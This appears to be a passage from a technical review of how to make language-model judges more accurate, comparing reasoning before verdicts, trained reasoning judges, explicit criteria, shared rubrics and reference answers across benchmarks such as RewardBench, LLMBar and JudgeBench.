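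The advantage of the mean comes almost entirely from breaking ties. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 69% of those. Since a tie already earned half credit, breaking ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o predicts 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0. Under Lail and Markham's strict rule, where ties earn nothing, the mean's advantage would be much larger.

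Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only short explanations, used one prompt design for each format, and did not average over many explanations. Averaging could restore some of the lost spread, since separate explanations may emphasize different strengths and flaws.

In the same study, GPT-4o ranked six answers either directly or after recording a verdict on each of the 15 possible pairs. Recording the verdicts first lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 62.4% on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and varied writing styles, and from 86.8% to 83.7% on MT-Bench. The judge gave no reasons for its verdicts, so it may have carried early mistakes into the ranking without checking them. Steps that require the judge to test a calculation could have a quite different effect.

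Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning first makes judges more stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most judges became less consistent when the prompt told them to skip the explanation. Weaker models such as Qwen3-30B declined most on the harder items, while a few strong ones, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. But Wang, Zhang and Choi found severe position bias more often when judges explained their reasoning first.

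### Built-in reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, so the researchers could turn reasoning on without changing the prompt. The judges compared the two answers in each RewardBench item in both orders. Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points at every size: from 52.0% to 62.0% for the 0.6B model, from 67.6% to 77.9% for the 1.7B model and from 79.1% to 89.7% for the 4B model.

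The non-thinking judge was also tested with four additions: a combination of several verdicts, seven worked examples, a rubric for each type of item, and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the estimated compute relative to the baseline, averaged over the categories.

| Condition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
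|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 19 points in both Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, and Chat Hard, which includes trick instructions and answers that sound good but are wrong. The gain was only one point in ordinary Chat, where the baseline was already right on 95% of items. Combining several verdicts hardly helped. Repeated runs can average out random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

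Safety was the exception. With the rubric, the judge scored 95.3%, well above its score with thinking, and the worked examples and the reference answer also beat thinking. The safety rubrics spelled out what counts as a good refusal, including that it should be clear and should not repeat harmful details. A judge can't work out a benchmark's refusal policy from the request alone, however long it reasons.

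In an item-by-item comparison, thinking corrected many more verdicts than it spoiled. In Chat Hard, 22.5% of items were judged correctly only with thinking and 4.0% only without it. In Reasoning, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. Formatting doesn't explain the gain, because fewer than 1% of the 4-billion-parameter model's replies lacked a readable verdict in either mode. The smallest model still scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with thinking, so a very weak judge may lack the ability to benefit from reasoning.

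The baseline judge probably wrote short explanations too, since its output accounted for 16 to 23% of its total estimated compute, far more than a single letter would need. Zhang and colleagues' non-thinking prompt also asks for a short explanation. Both studies therefore mostly measure how much long reasoning improves on a short explanation, which helps explain why they found large gains even though short explanations alone show weak results.

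Estimates of how much extra computation thinking requires depend on what researchers measure. Jayarao and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter model used less than twice as much compute with thinking as without it, but much of that compute goes into reading the prompt, which takes the same amount either way. Compute for writing the reply rose roughly four to seven times. Their estimates also give the same prompt-reading compute for all three model sizes, so the ratios may be imprecise. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that reasoning judges used about six times as many with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 19 times as many with 1.7 billion.

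Thinking also made verdicts harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one answer or that a human expert wrote it. They also lengthened wrong answers and swapped the order of the two answers. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict.

| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
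|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Majority opinion added | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Author named | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's social group added | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant story added | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answer lengthened | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Better accuracy probably accounts for part of this improvement. A judge that can check a calculation can rely less on length or order. On Reasoning, consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, almost exactly as much as accuracy did. However, naming an answer's author changed verdicts on Chat Hard slightly more often with thinking on.

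### Training a judge to reason

A general-purpose thinking mode uses skills the model learned for solving problems, but developers can also train a model specifically to reason about verdicts. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama models and 22,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the model writes several attempts, each containing reasoning and a verdict. An attempt scores 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The score depends only on the verdict, so the model learns whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

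The table compares three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model: the original, one trained on 800,000 general reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and J1. On JudgeBench, a model is scored as correct only if it picks the right response in both orders of presentation.

| Test | Original | General reasoning training | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
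| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checked answers | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

The gains are large on most tests with checkable answers but almost zero on human votes. One plausible reason is that reasoning can help the judge spot a wrong answer but can't help it predict which of two acceptable answers a particular person will like. The RewardBench figure is probably somewhat too high because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench accuracy to choose which version of the model to keep, so JudgeBench and the other tests are better evidence.

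These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because J1 also trained on thousands of labelled pairs. A model trained to output only the verdict might have improved too. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 9,000 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning before the verdict scored 2.6 points higher on average across three benchmarks than the version trained to give the verdict alone (79.2 against 76.6). The gap was only 0.2 points on RewardBench but 5.1 on RMB, another preference benchmark. The reasoning examples came from stronger models, so they may have taught the judge facts and standards as well as a habit of reasoning.

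Chen, Li and colleagues also broke down the gain on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89.5%, and an instruction to write a rubric first raised it to 90.1%. Having the judge sort each request into chat or reasoning, and write its own solution to the reasoning requests, raised it to 90.8%. Also starting from examples of good reasoning raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 3.7 points, and the two prompt changes together added 1.3. Those prompt changes were in place during training, so they don't show how much the same instructions would help an untrained judge. Each step after reinforcement learning added only about 20 correct RewardBench items, so a repeated training run could change their order.

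The wording of the reasoning prompt seems to matter less once a judge has learned to reason. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one with a simple instruction to think and the other with an instruction to plan the evaluation before carrying it out. The judges scored 85.7% and 85.8%, respectively, on RewardBench. The planning judge led by 2.3 points on JudgeBench, or about eight of its 350 pairs, and trailed by 1.6 points on RM-Bench. Each judge used the prompt it was trained with, so the results don't show that either would stay accurate with an unfamiliar prompt.

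More recent work applies this approach to agents, which take many actions to complete a task. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) notes that earlier reasoning judges for agents mostly gave each step only a score, which did little to help the agent correct mistakes in its reasoning.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when the judge can check an answer by working through the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen 3's thinking and non-thinking modes on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. With thinking on, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion one. The gains were largest relative to the extra computation on mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and factual knowledge improved little and sometimes fell.

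The examples suggest why reasoning first may not make a judge more accurate. Some items are too easy for reasoning to matter. With or without reasoning, the judge rejected an answer that attributed the red colour of Mars to copper oxide. On other items, longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to bring in irrelevant points or abandon a correct verdict. Reasoning also can't supply a fact the judge never learned.

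The length of the reasoning matters too. Chen, Li and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its average accuracy rose with the limit. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used mean ratings, a brief explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning items from 81.9% to 70.2%. On the same category, however, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model by 19 points. Length may explain the difference, because a sentence or two rarely leaves enough room to check a proof or trace a program, but the models and formats also differ.

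Because reasoning takes extra compute and helps more on some items than others, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide which items need it. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B as the quick judge and a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as the slow one. Reasoning on every item gave 79.9% accuracy and used 4.1 times as much compute as the quick judge. Choosing item by item gave 80.9% accuracy with 2.9 times as much compute. Letting the judge choose did not work, because the Qwen models selected reasoning for more than 99% of items.

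## Do explicit criteria make the judge more accurate?

Reasoning lets a judge check an answer, but the judge also has to know which faults matter. A criterion is a quality the judge is told to look for, such as correct facts or staying within a length limit. In most controlled tests, adding criteria raised accuracy by roughly one to three points. The gain was larger when a test penalized a fault that judges tend to overlook, but some criteria made judges less accurate.

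### Answers that look good but ignore the instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better on the surface. The researchers made most of these by finding or generating a similar instruction and using an answer to it as the wrong answer. For example, one instruction is to give the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula in full sentences and never gives the number. The researchers threw out candidates that ChatGPT judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed 95% of the time on a sample of the adversarial pairs.

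They then added three rules to a plain comparison prompt. The judge should put precise execution of the instruction ahead of other qualities such as helpfulness and detail, not accept answers containing more or less than the instruction asked for, and avoid bias, including bias from the order of the answers. In a further version, the judge first read the instruction alone and wrote up to three questions for checking an answer. When the instruction asked for three health tips, GPT-4's first question was whether the answer gave exactly three.

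The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs, averaged over their four subsets. Every row after the first includes the rules.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 60.7 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 65.2 | 37.1 | 30.6 |
| Short explanation first | 76.6 | 55.1 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Judge resolves conflicts between the two orders | 80.1 | 63.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
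| Judge writes its own questions | 82.0 | 66.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

The rules raised GPT-4's accuracy by nearly eight points, and adding questions it had generated itself raised it by about one more. When GPT-4 rated answers separately, the rules raised its accuracy by a similar amount, from 74.0% to 80.8%, so the gain didn't depend on comparing answers side by side. The rules didn't improve ChatGPT's accuracy. Its scores are below chance partly because the researchers had selected pairs that it had judged incorrectly.

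Most of GPT-4's gain came from pairs where the wrong answer responded to a different instruction. On the largest subset of this kind, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.7% with the rules and to 83.2% with the questions. On another subset of 47 pairs, where the wrong answer was GPT-4's plausible but unhelpful response to the original instruction, the rules added only 1.1 points. The questions lowered accuracy from the plain prompt's 76.6% to 73.4%, a difference of one or two pairs. Telling a judge to put the instruction first helps much more when the judge was giving too much weight to polish than when it can't detect what is wrong with the answer.

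The rules also nearly describe how Zeng and colleagues made the wrong answers. Part of the gain therefore comes from telling the judge the criteria for a better answer on this test. A developer who wants strict obedience to instructions has good reason to say so in the prompt, but the gain may not carry over to a test with different criteria.

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi et al., 2024) tested this by running 15 prompting methods with 25 open models on four datasets. The baseline was a direct prompt from LLMBar that already included rules against bias. The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 models. InstruSum is a set of summaries written to a specific request.

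| Prompt | LLMBar, natural pairs | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Judge writes its own questions | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Judge assesses each quality in a separate step | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 |
| Judge assesses all qualities in one step | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 |

Questions written for each instruction improved accuracy slightly on LLMBar and made almost no difference elsewhere. Having the judge assess a list of qualities in separate steps gave the best result of all 15 methods on the natural pairs and on MT-Bench, but lowered accuracy by 11 points on the adversarial pairs. A likely reason for the drop is that a polished answer to the wrong question can score higher on clarity, depth and tone and lower only on relevance. If the judge assesses these qualities separately, the first three can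 easily outweigh relevance, which should decide the comparison.

GPT-4o showed the same trade-off with the prompt from AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 70.2%, down from 84.5% with the baseline prompt, while its accuracy on MT-Bench was 83.7%, up from 79.8%. Which prompt appears better therefore depends on the dataset used to test them.

Liu, Shi and colleagues also found that weaker judges tended to gain more from the best alternative to the baseline, which added 9.4 points for Mistral-7B and 3.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. A developer should expect smaller gains, because these figures come from picking the best of 14 alternatives after seeing the results.

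### One sentence for each category

Lail and Markham, of the company Composo AI, tested a much smaller change. They added one sentence, chosen by the item's category, to the RewardBench 2 rating prompt and left the rest unchanged. They settled the wording of the five sentences before collecting any data, so they could not have reworded them to suit the results. They also tried averaging eight scores per response (ensembling), showing the judge an example with its score, and passing uncertain cases to a larger model.

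Lail and Markham say the test has 1,753 items without the Ties domain. The figure is 1,763 in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which also leaves out Ties, and in one of Lail and Markham's own runs. The ten-item difference is too small to change any of the conclusions.

GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% with the standard prompt, 74.7% with the criterion, 81.5% with eight scores averaged and 83.6% with both. Averaging raised accuracy about three times as much as the criterion did, but a good part of its gain may come from breaking ties. The table extends the earlier estimate of this effect to the criterion, again giving half a point for every tie.

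| Change, with GPT-5.4 | Gain under the strict rule | Tie rate | Gain with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the criterion | 3.0 | 20.4% → 17.4% | 1.5 |
| Average eight scores | 9.8 | 20.4% → 4.5% | 1.9 |
| Do both | 11.9 | 20.4% → 3.2% | 3.3 |
| Add the criterion when already averaging | 2.1 | 4.5% → 3.2% | 1.5 |

The last column is a lower limit, because it assumes that every tie was between the correct response and one other. If that were true of only half the ties, and the rest scored zero, averaging would add 5.8 points. Lail and Markham don't report which responses were in each tie, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range. If it is near the lower limit, one extra sentence would add almost as many points as seven extra scores per response.

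The way accuracy rises with the number of scores also suggests that ties matter a lot. Going from one score to two raised accuracy by 5.6 points, more than half of the total gain, and three scores gave 78.4%. Two whole-number scores can average to a half point, which is enough to separate many responses that had tied.

The effect of temperature fits the same explanation. With one score per response, GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at temperatures from 0 to 1. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy by 4.6 points at temperature 0 and by 9.8 points at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the average of eight scores approximates the probability-weighted mean, whose advantage also came mostly from breaking ties.

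Unlike averaging, the criterion barely reduced the noise in the judge's scores. The typical spread among eight scores for the same response was 0.31 points with the criterion and 0.32 without it. Lail and Markham conclude that the criterion moves the scores of different responses further apart, which would explain why it still helped after averaging had removed most of the noise.

### The headline gain and the mathematics criterion

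Lail and Markham's headline result, a 13.5-point gain in accuracy, compares two different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% with the criterion and eight scores, while the 72.3% baseline came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger and more expensive model, with the standard prompt and one score. Haiku already reached 84.8% with eight scores and no criterion, so the criterion added one point. Lail and Markham give no single-score figure for Haiku, so its full gain is unknown. Within a single model, adding both the criterion and eight scores raised accuracy by 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.1 for Sonnet.

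Haiku with both changes was still cheaper and more accurate than GPT-5.4 with both changes. Haiku cost 1.3 times as much as one score per response from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 with both changes cost 5.3 times as much as that baseline. GPT-5.4 mini with both changes matched the 81.5% accuracy of GPT-5.4 with averaging alone, at about a quarter of the price.

The next table shows accuracy with eight scores, before and after adding the criterion. The last row is the average of the five categories, weighted equally as in RewardBench 2.

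| Category | The added sentence asks whether the response | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Is correct and makes no unsupported claims | 86.7 → 89.1 | 84.7 → 87.1 | 82.5 → 86.1 |
| Focus | Answers the query and stays on topic | 81.8 → 82.8 | 83.2 → 82.8 | 83.0 → 82.2 |
| Math | Has valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate answer | 74.9 → 79.2 | 89.0 → 75.3 | 90.2 → 89.6 |
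| Precise instruction following | Meets every explicit constraint | 44.7 → 48.8 | 52.9 → 59.6 | 64.4 → 68.1 |
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous content | 92.1 → 93.2 | 88.0 → 91.9 | 94.4 → 94.0 |
| All items | | 81.5 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 83.4 | 84.8 → 85.8 |
| Average of categories | | 76.0 → 78.6 | 79.6 → 79.3 | 82.9 → 84.0 |

The mathematics sentence helped GPT-5.4, made almost no difference to Haiku and lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 13.7 points, or about 25 of the 183 items, which is too many to attribute to chance. Sonnet also lost 7.2 points with a single score. Without the loss in mathematics, its overall gain from criteria would have been about 2.1 points, the same as GPT-5.4's. When the categories are weighted equally, Sonnet was slightly less accurate with criteria than without them. Lail and Markham write that the gains generalize across providers, which is true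 of the overall figures but not of Sonnet's results in mathematics.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. The sentence calls for correct steps as well as a correct final answer, so Sonnet may have marked down responses that reached the right answer but contained a small mistake or skipped a step. It may also have given several responses the same very low or very high score, and the strict rule would have counted those ties as errors. Tie rates for each category would help distinguish these explanations.

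### A criterion can reveal the category

Lail and Markham chose the sentence using the benchmark's category label. In ordinary use, requests have no label, so someone or something would first have to work out which criterion applies. The label also gives information about the answer. According to Malik and colleagues, each Safety item has one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do, so a sentence about refusing harmful requests almost identifies the correct response. In Focus, where the wrong responses answer an altered request, the added sentence is an instruction to check whether the response addresses the actual query.

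Explicit criteria didn't always help, though. In precise instruction following, the sentence is an instruction to the judge to check the constraints, which are what the wrong responses break. With one score, GPT-5.4's accuracy still fell from 34.0% to 32.1%. A judge that can't reliably tell whether a text avoids the letter "u" will not improve much by being told that the letter matters. Accuracy rose four to seven points with eight scores, but this category has only about 160 items, and the margin of error for a single GPT-5.4 result is close to eight points.

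The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the wording of the criteria and how much from the category they reveal. Giving the judge all five sentences and letting it decide which applies could separate the two effects. Lail and Markham also tested only one wording for each category and turned off the models' built-in reasoning. A judge that reasons at length might work out on its own that a mathematics answer should be correct.

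### Scored examples and larger models

Lail and Markham's third technique was meant to keep the judge's scale consistent. Before GPT-5.4 scored the four responses, they showed it an example: another request from the same category, with one response and the score the judge had given it. With one score per response, a correct example response raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.4%, a wrong one raised it to 73.8%, and showing both raised it to 72.8%. A correct example from a different category also gave 72.4%, so the example probably didn't teach the judge anything about the subject. When eight scores per response were averaged, every version was within half a percentage point of averaging without an example. Combining the example with criteria and averaging gave 82.6%, slightly less than criteria and averaging without it.

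The fourth technique used GPT-5.4 mini first and switched to GPT-5.4 when the smaller model's eight scores for a response varied widely. This variation predicted errors poorly. Given one item the judge got wrong and one it got right, the wrong one had more variation only about 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Replacing the scores of a few responses also rarely changed the winner, which depends on how all four responses compare.

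In one version, the software blended the two models' scores and gave the larger model more weight as the variation grew. Its accuracy was 83.2% on the items used to choose its settings. When Lail and Markham chose the settings on 80% of the items and tested them on the other 20%, accuracy was 80.2%, no better than the 81.5% from averaging GPT-5.4's scores alone. The smaller test has a margin of error of about four points, so it can't show that blending was worse, but the apparent gain disappeared once the settings were chosen and tested on different items.

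### Criteria that the judge writes itself

A fixed sentence for each category can't mention the details of a particular request. A judge can write more specific criteria, but it can also write irrelevant or harmful ones. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of criteria before training their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM. They had two untrained judges score answers with no criteria, with criteria the judges wrote themselves, and with a filtered set. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each item and used them to score the answers four times, and the researchers kept the criteria that led to the right verdict.

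| Judge and test | No criteria | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, RewardBench Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction following | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own criteria, while the weaker Gemma gained five points on one test and nothing on the other. The filtered criteria did better in every case, but the filter used the correct answers, which a judge doesn't have in practice, so the last column is an optimistic estimate of how much well-chosen criteria could help.

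Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better criteria without such a filter. The model reads the request and the answers, writes criteria, comments on each answer and gives scores from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it earns +1 if the best answer alone gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie for first place. After training, it can repeat the process with new criteria each time and add up each answer's scores. Eight rounds produce totals from 8 to 80, which separate answers more finely than a single score and reflect a wider range of criteria. A second model can identify and exclude unreliable rounds.

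### Shared criteria make separate ratings comparable

When a judge rates answers one at a time, it may write different criteria for each. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters, using Qwen3-Max as the judge. In the first condition, the judge rated each answer without writing criteria. In the second, it wrote new criteria for each answer after reading the request and that answer. In the third, it wrote one set of criteria from the request alone and used it for all the answers.

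| Benchmark | Answers per request | No criteria requested | Separate criteria for each answer | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Sharing added 0.3 points on the benchmark with two answers, 1.0 on the one with four and 1.5 on the one with six. Hu and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of answers, which is plausible, but the three benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

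Scoring both answers by the same criteria can help, because criteria that are too harsh or too generous affect both scores and can leave the order unchanged. Suppose answer X would get 6 under demanding criteria and 8 under lenient ones, while the slightly worse answer Y would get 5 and 7. Under shared criteria, X wins by a point either way. But if the judge writes demanding criteria for X and lenient ones for Y, Y wins by 7 to 6.

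Measurements of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters suggest that such errors are large. When the model scored an answer four times using the same criteria, the variance of the scores was 0.62. When it wrote new criteria each time, the variance was 1.42. All of this variation affects the comparison between answers if each answer is scored with its own criteria.

Hu and colleagues then trained this small model on about 5,700 pairs of answers with a known preference. For each request, the model wrote four sets of criteria and scored both answers twice under each set. The reward for a set of criteria was the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher. For example, if the preferred answer gets 8 and 7 and the other gets 7 and 5, the preferred answer wins three of the four comparisons and ties one, so the reward is 0.75. The evaluations were rewarded in a similar way, which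 trained the model both to write criteria and to apply them.

Average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose from 72.8% for the original model to 76.5% after training on examples from Qwen3-Max, and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When the final model had to use criteria written by the version trained only on the examples, it scored 80.0%. Better criteria therefore account for about 1.1 of the 4.6 points gained during reinforcement learning, and better use of the criteria accounts for the other 3.5. The contribution from better criteria is modest for a method designed around improving them, although training on varied criteria may also have taught the model to apply them well.

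Shared criteria also helped in training, where a judge's benchmark accuracy is often a poor guide to its usefulness. Hu and colleagues used their judge's scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's ArenaHard score rose from 66.5 to 77.6. With a similar judge trained without shared criteria, it rose only to 72.1. On creative writing, the score rose from 14.4 to 49.1 with the first judge and to 39.9 with the second. Language models do the scoring in ArenaHard, so these gains could partly reflect preferences they share with the training judges.

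### Criteria that go against majority taste

Many requests have more than one acceptable answer, and which is better depends on the criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) collected 10,794 comparisons in which LMArena users had judged two answers to a creative or everyday request. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. Without criteria, Skywork-Reward-V2, the leading model on RewardBench 2, agreed with the users' choices only 68 to 69% of the time.

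GPT-4o then read each pair and wrote two sets of criteria, one favouring each answer. A judge received one of the sets and had to pick the answer that set favoured. If judges simply applied the criteria, they would do equally well whether or not the criteria favoured the answer the user had chosen.

| Judge | Criteria match the user's choice | Criteria favour the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
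| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for this task | 97.0 | 97.5 |

Every untrained judge did worse when the criteria went against the user's choice, and Gemini's score fell by almost 12 points. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the general public's preferences and revert to them even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, a judge told to prefer short answers may still pick a long one if most people would like it.

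GPT-4o may have written less convincing criteria for the answer people liked less, which could explain part of the gap. No user actually chose that answer for the reasons GPT-4o gave. The trained model's results count against this explanation, because it did equally well in both conditions, so the criteria must have contained enough information to pick the right answer. But it was trained on criteria that GPT-4o had written in the same way, so it may have learned habits of phrasing that the other judges had no chance to learn. Criteria written by real users would make a better test.

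GPT-4o had seen both answers when it described what would make each one win, so its criteria were also tidier than real ones would be. Jia and colleagues imitated some of the untidiness of real criteria in the cases that went against the user's choice. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83.5% when they removed some criteria, to 82.2% when they added irrelevant ones, and to 72.1% when they replaced some with criteria that favoured the other answer. The trained model stayed above 93% throughout.

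The trained judge ranked 12 language models under different criteria. DeepSeek-R1 came first for in-depth analysis and last for concise, readable answers, while the reverse was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

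## Do reference answers, worked examples and assigned roles help?

Besides criteria and instructions to reason, developers also give judges a reference answer to check the candidates against, examples of finished judgements, or a role such as "impartial judge". A correct reference answer can raise accuracy a great deal, but developers usually don't have one in ordinary use. Worked examples give uneven gains, and there is little evidence that roles help.

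### Solving the problem before seeing the answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to problems it could solve. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when asked directly. When judging two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct.

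They then tried three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing the two answers to each question in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. When the prompt instead included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written in a separate call, it accepted a wrong answer in 3. The separate call matters because a judge that has already read the candidate answers may copy their errors into its own working, as Zheng and colleagues observed. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could be chance.

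Later models have a similar weakness. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. On the multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro that it had solved itself, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.96 when judging right answers but only 0.60 when judging wrong ones. All 11 judges marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. A judge can therefore solve a question and still fail to check another answer against its own solution, and a reference answer in the prompt makes that check harder to skip.

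### Correct, self-written and wrong references

A reference answer written by the judge is only as good as the judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) measured how much this matters on business and finance questions and on the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

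The table shows Cohen's kappa between judges and experts when the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
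| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The judge's own answer was a useful reference only when the judge had solved the question. Otherwise it didn't help and may have done harm, although the drops for Llama and Qwen are within the margin of error. The human reference restored most of the lost agreement. These judges could already reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five runs, so neither reasoning nor repetition had made up for the missing knowledge.

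Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. In a test that covered only questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa averaged over the judges was 0.69 with the human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. References taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, about the same as no reference, so a plausible error does more damage than irrelevant text. Part of the fall to 0.21 comes from judges following the instruction to use the reference, since a judge that follows a wrong reference will reject correct answers. Some judges overruled the wrong reference and graded correctly, which improved agreement with the experts but broke that instruction.

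GPT-4o's answers also worked well as references once people had checked that they were correct, with a kappa of 0.61. So a developer may be able to verify a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch, which took about an hour per question for the finance set. Skipping the check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 published MT-Bench references for mathematics and reasoning, which GPT-4 had written.

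Judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and this gap was especially large when they used their own reference or none. If a judge repeats its mistake when writing the reference, its wrong answer will match the reference and appear correct.

### Why writing an answer first helped little on JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on problems they often can't solve. The researchers took difficult questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

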